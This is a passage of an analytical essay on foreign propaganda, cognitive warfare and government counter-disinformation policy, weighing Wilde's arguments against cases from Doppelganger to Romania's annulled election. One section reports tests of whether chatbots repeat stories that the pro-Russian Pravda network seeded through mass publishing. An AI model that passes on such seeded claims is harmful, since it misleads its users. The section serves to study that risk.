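But Euronews (2025) reports that sanctions and investigations had also weakened the campaign. Several European IT companies cut it off after investigators showed that it was using them. Exposure can help a contractor win money from the Kremlin and still make its work harder by depriving it of servers. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, found the campaign still active in German-speaking countries in 2024.

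In *Engineering Human Souls*, Jukes says a newer leak from the agency contains plans for "cognitive strikes", and he sees a professional system of political warfare in the files. But the agency had already exaggerated to impress its sponsors, so the phrase is better evidence of what it wanted to sell than of its abilities.

### Can fear of propaganda do the propagandist's work?

Before the leak, Olga Belogolova, Lee Foster, Thomas Rid and Wilde had argued in the Foreign Affairs article *Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat* (2024) that officials who exaggerate foreign propaganda help the governments that produce it. Belogolova had worked on countering influence operations at Facebook, and Foster had analysed them for the cybersecurity company Mandiant.

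Researchers use the term "perception hacking" for gaining influence by persuading people that an influence operation is widespread or effective, whether or not it is. If a false story convinces almost nobody, but a politician announces that it has captured the opposing party, voters may conclude that their opponents are foreign puppets. The propagandist has then increased mistrust even though the story itself failed to persuade. Belogolova and colleagues consider this mistrust a greater danger to American democracy than the interference itself.

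One of their examples is a rumour that Ukrainian officials had bought yachts with foreign aid. An article published by a Russian intelligence front claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky's advisers had spent $75 million on two yachts, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene shared it. News organisations accused Republicans of "parroting" Russian propaganda. But J.D. Vance, then a senator, had joked about a yacht for Zelensky in July 2023, five months before the Russians took up the theme. The US government had already exposed and sanctioned the front, but it kept publishing.

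That chronology shows that the Russians didn't start the rumour, but not that they added nothing, since they gave Greene a supposed news report, with a price, to share. Belogolova and colleagues make the same point about Operation Denver, a communist campaign of the 1980s that blamed the US Army for creating HIV. Historians have found that American activists invented the story and that Soviet and East German intelligence spread it. A campaign may increase the audience for a rumour it didn't invent.

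The article is also more confident than Wilde's other work. It states that foreign disinformation does not influence a significant proportion of Americans, whereas Wilde usually argues that nobody can measure the effect well enough to know. It doesn't measure the mistrust that hype causes either. The Doppelganger files later provided good evidence that alarm can help propagandists in their jobs, but showing that it damages public trust requires evidence from the public.

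Their practical advice doesn't depend on settling this. They accept that playing down propaganda can leave the public unprepared. They want investigators to ask, before exposing an operation, whether they can prove their claims and whether publicity will revive a story that few people had noticed. They point out that security firms and researchers have an incentive not to ask, because a dramatic exposé can bring press coverage, grants and investment.

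The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group that tracks foreign interference, draws a different conclusion from the same domestic divisions, arguing that Russia no longer needs masses of troll-farm content because "the fire is already raging" in American politics and a small intervention is enough. This would explain how a campaign with a small audience might still matter. But if Americans were already furious with one another, it would be very hard to tell whether the intervention had made any difference.

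### Hacked campaigns and election interference

In August 2024 Iranian hackers targeted the accounts of US presidential candidates' advisers, and reporters received stolen emails from the Trump campaign. *The Misguided Emphasis on U.S. Political Campaign Hacks* (Wilde, 2024) objected to treating such thefts and attacks on voting systems as a single problem of "election security". Officials can map the systems that count votes, keep paper ballots and audit the result, but they have no comparable way to secure public debate and can't reliably separate foreign influence from ordinary politics. Wilde wanted the hackers to face consequences, but he thought the leak of a campaign's embarrassing emails "hardly warrants catastrophizing".

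The distinction is useful, but Wilde again treats an unknown effect as a small one. He also praises journalists for handling the Iranian material cautiously, but their caution would matter little if coverage had no effect.

Leaks also avoid Doppelganger's main weakness. In the podcast about the leaked files, Quinta Jurecic of Lawfare suggested that Russia's most effective influence operation in 2016 was arguably its theft and leaking of Democratic Party and Clinton campaign material, because it got into the headlines, and Rid agreed. The Twitter study by Eady and colleagues didn't cover this operation.

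*Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered*, part of an investigation into the Russian operation Secondary Infektion, concludes that genuine leaks can have far more impact than social media posts. Platforms can delete fake accounts, but they can't reasonably delete reporting on real documents that the public has an interest in seeing. CREST's *Estimating the Effects on the UK of State Information Influence* lists another "hack and leak" operation before Britain's 2019 election. This evidence shows that Wilde can't dismiss leaks by pointing to the small audiences of fake accounts, though it doesn't prove that a leak decided an election.

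In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016), the political scientist Dov Levin studied American and Soviet or Russian interventions in foreign elections between 1946 and 2000. He found that an intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points on average, enough to decide a close election. This counts against any general claim that foreign powers can't influence elections.

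But Levin's cases included campaign funding, public threats and promises of aid as well as propaganda, and he found that open interventions worked better than secret ones. A voter who hears that a foreign government will cut off aid has a practical reason to reconsider. We therefore can't use the average to estimate what a network of fake accounts would achieve. Wilde accepts in *From Panic to Policy* that the success of foreign subversion seems to depend partly on existing political conditions in the target country.

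### Chinese money and cheap AI

Wilde's evidence is mostly about Russia, and China may have more money and patience. But the evidence for Chinese success has similar gaps. The leaked GoLaxy documents describe what a company hoped to do, and Taiwan's counts of fake accounts measure only activity. In 2023 Meta removed more than 7,700 Facebook accounts linked to a Chinese operation called Spamouflage, and found that the operation had struggled to reach people outside its own network of fake accounts. Heavy spending hadn't produced an audience by then, but it could fund years of experiments to find one.

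AI has made propaganda much easier to produce. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a news site with ties to Russia that began using AI to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as the earlier ones. However, the researchers recruited those readers for the experiment, while propagandists still have to find an audience themselves.

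Chatbots might spread propaganda to people who never visit the sites that publish it. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in 2025 that one of the network's English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. But when NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false stories the network had spread, the chatbots repeated them in 33% of their answers.

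*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), a smaller test of four chatbots by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, found much less of this. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mostly in answers about obscure claims that reliable outlets had barely covered. NewsGuard had chosen stories that the network was already spreading, and some of its prompts imitated a user trying to produce disinformation, so its 33% figure does not estimate how often ordinary users see disinformation. The network's reach through chatbots depends on how many people ask questions that reliable outlets have not answered, and neither test measured that.

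## What are the dangers of defending minds as a security task?

Wilde's third claim is that governments can damage free expression and public trust while trying to protect them. This warning is strongest when officials judge what citizens say or believe, and much weaker when they seize a covert network's servers or train soldiers to recognise a forged order. Wilde doesn't clearly separate these measures in his 2024 article.

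### From uncertainty to intervention

Political scientists use "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional state measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in the 1990s. In their account, someone with authority declares that something valuable faces a threat to its survival, and an audience has to accept this claim before the measures can follow. For example, a health ministry could let doctors and journalists respond to a false rumour about vaccines, or it could call the rumour an attack and give the job to an intelligence agency that works in secret.

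Wilde doesn't use the word "securitization" in *From Panic to Policy*, so it is an analyst's label for his argument. He comes close when he writes that liberal democracies face limits on which speech issues they can "cast as national security concerns".

Wilde's discussion of "ontological security" is about as close as his article comes to the vocabulary of cognitive security. The term means a state's or society's sense of a stable identity and routine, as distinct from its physical safety. He draws on research that divides information threats into technological threats to networks, intelligence threats that expose a state to surprise, and cognitive threats that disturb the public's sense of well-being. He thinks Russia breached the defences against all three in 2016, perhaps most jarringly the cognitive ones.

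In Wilde's account, Americans during the Cold War knew what nuclear weapons could do but were unsure of Soviet capabilities and intentions, whereas with online propaganda they know the hostile intent and the methods but not the effects. He thinks such uncertainty makes states anxious, and that they then adopt excessive remedies in the hope of restoring a familiar order. Some leaders also remember when information came from the top down, through far fewer outlets.

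By 2020 the United States was using its military, police, diplomats, spies and economic powers to stop foreigners from undermining confidence in elections. Its Cyber Command had reportedly disrupted a Russian troll farm around the 2018 midterms, and by autumn 2020 intelligence agencies were warning the public directly about Russian influence. Wilde argues that people inevitably associate government agencies with partisan agendas, so an agency that tries to clean up public debate can't be credibly neutral and ends up lowering the trust it was supposed to protect.

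The interventions are well documented, but it is harder to show that anxiety caused them, because officials also had reason to act on Russia's actual interference. The final step, from intervention to lost trust, has the least evidence. Wilde cites a 2024 study by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch to suggest that alarm about online manipulation may reduce faith in democracy and increase support for curbs on speech. The study is relevant, but it concerns alarm rather than the work of government agencies, for which Wilde relies mostly on examples.

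### Four American cases

One of his examples is a small network of fake social media profiles that US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, reportedly created to spread its messages. Wilde objects that the profiles were easy to detect and looked like the Russian behaviour that had outraged Washington in 2016. The Pentagon opened a review of its clandestine psychological operations in 2022. In June 2024 Reuters reported a worse case, in which the US military used fake accounts during the pandemic to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines. Both cases support the charge of hypocrisy, but they were American attempts to influence foreigners, so they don't show that defending Americans from propaganda threatens Americans' speech.

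The Department of Homeland Security is a better example for Wilde. In April 2022 it announced a Disinformation Governance Board, which critics immediately called a "Ministry of Truth", and it abolished the board four months later. In February 2025 the department's cybersecurity agency placed on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. The board had barely begun work, so its fate is evidence of how little trust such a body can command, but little evidence of how it would have affected free speech.

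Wilde also mentions allegations of "soft censorship" through government pressure on social media platforms. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials who urged platforms to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing, because they hadn't shown a sufficient link between the officials' requests and the platforms' decisions to restrict their posts. The Court therefore didn't decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, it had held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Officials may still try to persuade platforms, but a company may not feel free to refuse a request from a government that can regulate it.

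When Wilde wrote about TikTok, the House of Representatives had just passed a bill to force its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or face a ban. He quoted a commentator who called a ban an undemocratic response to "an unproven risk". The bill became law in April 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025). The Court relied on the danger that China would collect data about some 170 million American users, not on the government's other argument, which Wilde disputes, that China could covertly manipulate what they saw. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and in January 2026 a majority-American joint venture took over the US business, with ByteDance keeping just under a fifth.

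### Citizens as vulnerable brains

Wilde worries mainly about institutions, while Hedvig Ördén's *The Neuropolitical Imaginaries of Cognitive Warfare* (2024) examines what the concept of cognitive warfare implies about citizens. Ördén studied discussions launched by the NATO Innovation Hub, for which du Cluzel wrote his study. She uses "imaginary" to mean a shared picture of how science and technology will reorganise politics.

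Ördén argues that if outsiders can interfere with the human mind at will, agency belongs chiefly to the skilled "cartographer" who uses neuroscience to map minds and persuade them. Security becomes a contest for "cognitive superiority" that one side can win only at the other's expense, and brain scientists become authorities on defence. This also creates what she calls a neuro-security dilemma. Once neuroscience is part of the contest, the scientists' work becomes a vulnerability, and they can continue it only if they comply with security rules.

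The change matters for democracy because citizens are supposed to have reasons for their votes, which opponents can answer. If an official regards a voter's opposition to sending weapons to Ukraine as a symptom of manipulation, the official has no need to answer her arguments and may try to treat her supposed vulnerability instead. Ördén's evidence comes from discussions about the future, so it doesn't show that NATO governments already deal with citizens this way.

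Henning Lahmann applies the securitization critique to cognitive warfare in *European Security and the Threat of 'Cognitive Warfare'* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). He begins with a 2023 NATO video that tells viewers their minds are "under constant attack". He describes projects to find and counter disinformation with AI, including a concept for a monitoring system that might eventually send warnings to citizens' phones. To follow a campaign across platforms, such a system would have to monitor online traffic generally, and developers would probably need large amounts of personal data to train it.

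Defending minds as a security task would also require distinguishing a foreign agent from a citizen who repeats the same falsehood for her own reasons and may have a constitutional right to do so. In 2023 commentators blamed Russia for the panic about bedbugs in Paris, but Lahmann thinks Russian operatives probably just exploited a rumour that was already spreading. He asks at what point the rumour became cognitive warfare. He also imagines a citizen who dislikes the government receiving an official alert that a story about vaccine dangers is Russian propaganda. She might well trust the government less as a result.

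Most of the systems he criticises were still concepts. He accepts that disinformation is a real problem and that some of it, such as war propaganda, can be illegal. But his objection is more precise than Wilde's, because he identifies the decision that would endanger speech, namely a state's automated judgment about which citizens are taking part in an attack.

### Would Wilde's remedy help an agency?

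Wilde recommends that governments deliberately ignore more foreign propaganda. They should assume that even the best-funded propagandists work under heavy constraints, "possibly to marginal effects", and should concentrate on earning trust at home. He expects AI-generated fakes to make constant vigilance even more burdensome and less effective.

Wilde draws on a survey of 22 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), published in 2022, to explain where trust comes from. In his summary, trust depends on whether people, especially those in poorer, less educated and minority groups, have equal access to policymaking. It also depends on whether policymakers respond to citizens' concerns and on how corrupt people think their government is.

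These are sensible priorities for a government as a whole, but they give an agency little guidance. To support ignoring propaganda, Wilde cites a paper on "critical ignoring", a skill for individual internet users. An individual can scroll past a suspicious post, but a counterintelligence officer who finds 500 fake accounts has to investigate before she can know that they are safe to ignore. She needs a threshold, such as the size of the accounts' audience or signs that established media have picked up their stories, and Wilde doesn't propose one. The Foreign Affairs article he co-wrote later that year is more useful here because it lists questions to ask before exposing an operation.

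Wilde's assumption that propagandists work under heavy constraints puts the burden of proof on those who want to intervene. That could help in a budget dispute, but he doesn't say what evidence would be enough. The OECD findings, as he reports them, concern trust in institutions and don't show that trusting citizens resist propaganda better. The officer also can't reduce corruption or reform lobbying before an election three weeks away. Wilde acknowledges that the task isn't simple and argues only that it is no less likely to succeed than trying to cure human fallibility with technology.

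### Defending debate without policing it

A government can also act against covert operations without judging citizens' opinions. The US Justice Department relied on laws against money laundering and trademark infringement when it moved to seize Doppelganger's domains. Americans' constitutional right to receive foreign propaganda, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), doesn't give a Russian contractor a right to impersonate the Washington Post. Cyber Command's operation against the troll farm didn't require anyone to remove an American's post. Wilde lists it among the measures that carry risks, but the risks he names, such as giving Russian operatives undeserved prestige in Moscow, have little to do with free expression.

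European proponents of cognitive security also claim to protect open debate. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, a brief from the EU's security research institute, Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková (2025) disavow any "facile notion of incontestable truth". They recommend identifying illegitimate influence with a test called DIDI, for deception, intention, disruption and interference. Investigators ask whether the source or purpose is hidden, whether someone intends harm, whether the disruption outweighs any benefit, and whether the activity belongs to a covert effort to destabilise society.

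The question about hidden sources partly addresses Lahmann's concern, because officials can establish that a foreign state secretly runs an account without deciding whether its posts are true. The question about disruption is more dangerous, because someone has to decide how much benefit a political message brings, and governments judge that poorly when the message is about them.

Catena and colleagues also want the EU to write "cognitive-vulnerability mapping" into its strategies and to require cognitive threat assessments in every evaluation of hybrid threats, which combine military and other forms of pressure. This comes close to the cartography Ördén describes. But they also propose teams to protect civilians, soldiers and journalists from hostile publication of their private data, which would not restrict citizens' political speech.

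The GCSP paper calls disinformation a new kind of "WMD", but it also calls for support for good journalism and praises Finland for teaching children about disinformation from primary school. Teaching children to check sources poses little threat to free expression. If most of the remedies are ordinary education and media policy, it isn't obvious why they need the language of weapons, which could later help someone justify harsher measures.

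Romania has already taken a much harsher measure. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled a presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round. Declassified intelligence suggested Russian interference, which Russia denies, and artificial accounts had reportedly promoted Georgescu on TikTok. The GCSP paper uses the case to show how disinformation harms democracies, and acknowledges that it is hard to respond without undermining democratic processes. The court also cited undeclared campaign funding, which investigators can prove without knowing why people voted as they did. Wilde's warning matters most in a case like this, because cancelling an election is about as large an intervention as a democracy can make, and the evidence about the accounts doesn't establish how many votes they changed.

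### Washington's retreat and return

The United States has since tested his argument by closing many of the bodies he worried about. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, shut in December 2024 after Congress let its mandate expire. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the center's successor, accusing it of censorship and waste, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*.

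According to FOX 29's *State Department shuts down disinformation office targeting Russia, China, Iran*, the center had focused on foreign operations but occasionally named American websites and accounts that it thought were amplifying propaganda. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025), the Republican chairman called it "an un-American assault on free speech". David Salvo of the Alliance for Securing Democracy said the closure would do lasting harm to US security. In *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X* (2026), Tom Uren, who had dealt with the center, thought it had rightly concentrated on foreign interference.

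This fits Wilde's prediction that such agencies can't stay above partisan politics. It doesn't show that they caused the distrust, since politicians can also create distrust by attacking them. The argument continued in November 2026, when the State Department published internal emails from USAID, the former foreign aid agency. CBS News' *USAID documents reveal agency's push to control "disinformation"* covers officials' discussions of countering disinformation. One of the people named in the files calls the release a smear in Fivenson and Friends of USAID (2026), in *Why is the US government using Russian propaganda tactics to smear Americans?*

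The retreat also had practical drawbacks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*, writes that before the 2026 midterm elections, states and companies reported getting less federal help while AI made foreign operations easier. This does not prove that propaganda changed votes, but Wilde's advice to ignore minor operations depends on somebody still being able to detect operations and recognise the serious ones.

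Washington kept intervening after it closed an office in the name of free speech, and it was still tempted to imitate the adversary. Raphael Satter of Reuters reported that Rubio told embassies in March 2026 to counter anti-American propaganda by using X and working with military psychological operations units. Uren quotes a Guardian account of the cable, which told diplomats to recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders so that American-funded messages would "feel locally organic". These are real people, unlike Central Command's fake profiles, but the deception is similar if they hide who pays them.

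The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) promises to protect the American "way of life" from "destructive propaganda and influence operations, cultural subversion" and other threats. It also forbids officials to abuse their powers under the pretext of "protecting our democracy", and it treats foreign attempts to censor Americans as a threat to sovereignty. The strategy doesn't define "cultural subversion" in that passage, and it separately calls for restoring the country's "spiritual and cultural health". Protecting national culture in this way is very close to what Wilde means by ontological security. An administration that rejects its predecessor's campaign against disinformation can still present a change in national culture as a security threat.

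Some officers have already read the passage as an instruction. In Small Wars Journal's *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (2026), John Wilcox, a US Army colonel, and others claim that it puts propaganda and cultural subversion on a par with ballistic missile proliferation, but it only lists them alongside espionage, predatory trade and trafficking, without ranking them. Wilcox and his co-authors want influence specialists to act within preset limits instead of waiting for approval each time, and to give more weight to the risk of inaction than to the risk of mistakes. Their most vivid examples are hypothetical. In one, a deepfake starts riots while lawyers deliberate, and in the other, a soldier stops fighting because of a fake video of his wife. Wilde predicted that uncertainty about the threat would lead to such demands for more intervention.

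In *Building the Mental Golden Dome* (2026), Air Force colonel James Davitch makes a proposal that is much harder for Wilde to fault. He borrows the name of the planned US missile shield, but his definition of "defensive cognitive warfare" covers only friendly forces. He would train them to look for evidence against their own beliefs and have exercise teams feed them false reports and deepfaked orders. Assessors would then check whether a unit could still identify and engage a target without serious delay or error. This gives the defence an observable test, which broader versions of cognitive warfare lack. Davitch also says the military should not become the "arbiter of truth".

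Training soldiers to spot forged orders doesn't police public debate, but under Davitch's programme a commander could easily start counting doubts about a war as a weakness in the force's cognitive defences. Davitch wants commanders to report on those defences every quarter. He justifies the programme with a Russian claim about Ukrainian bioweapons, which he says was meant to erode popular support for Ukraine, including inside the US military.
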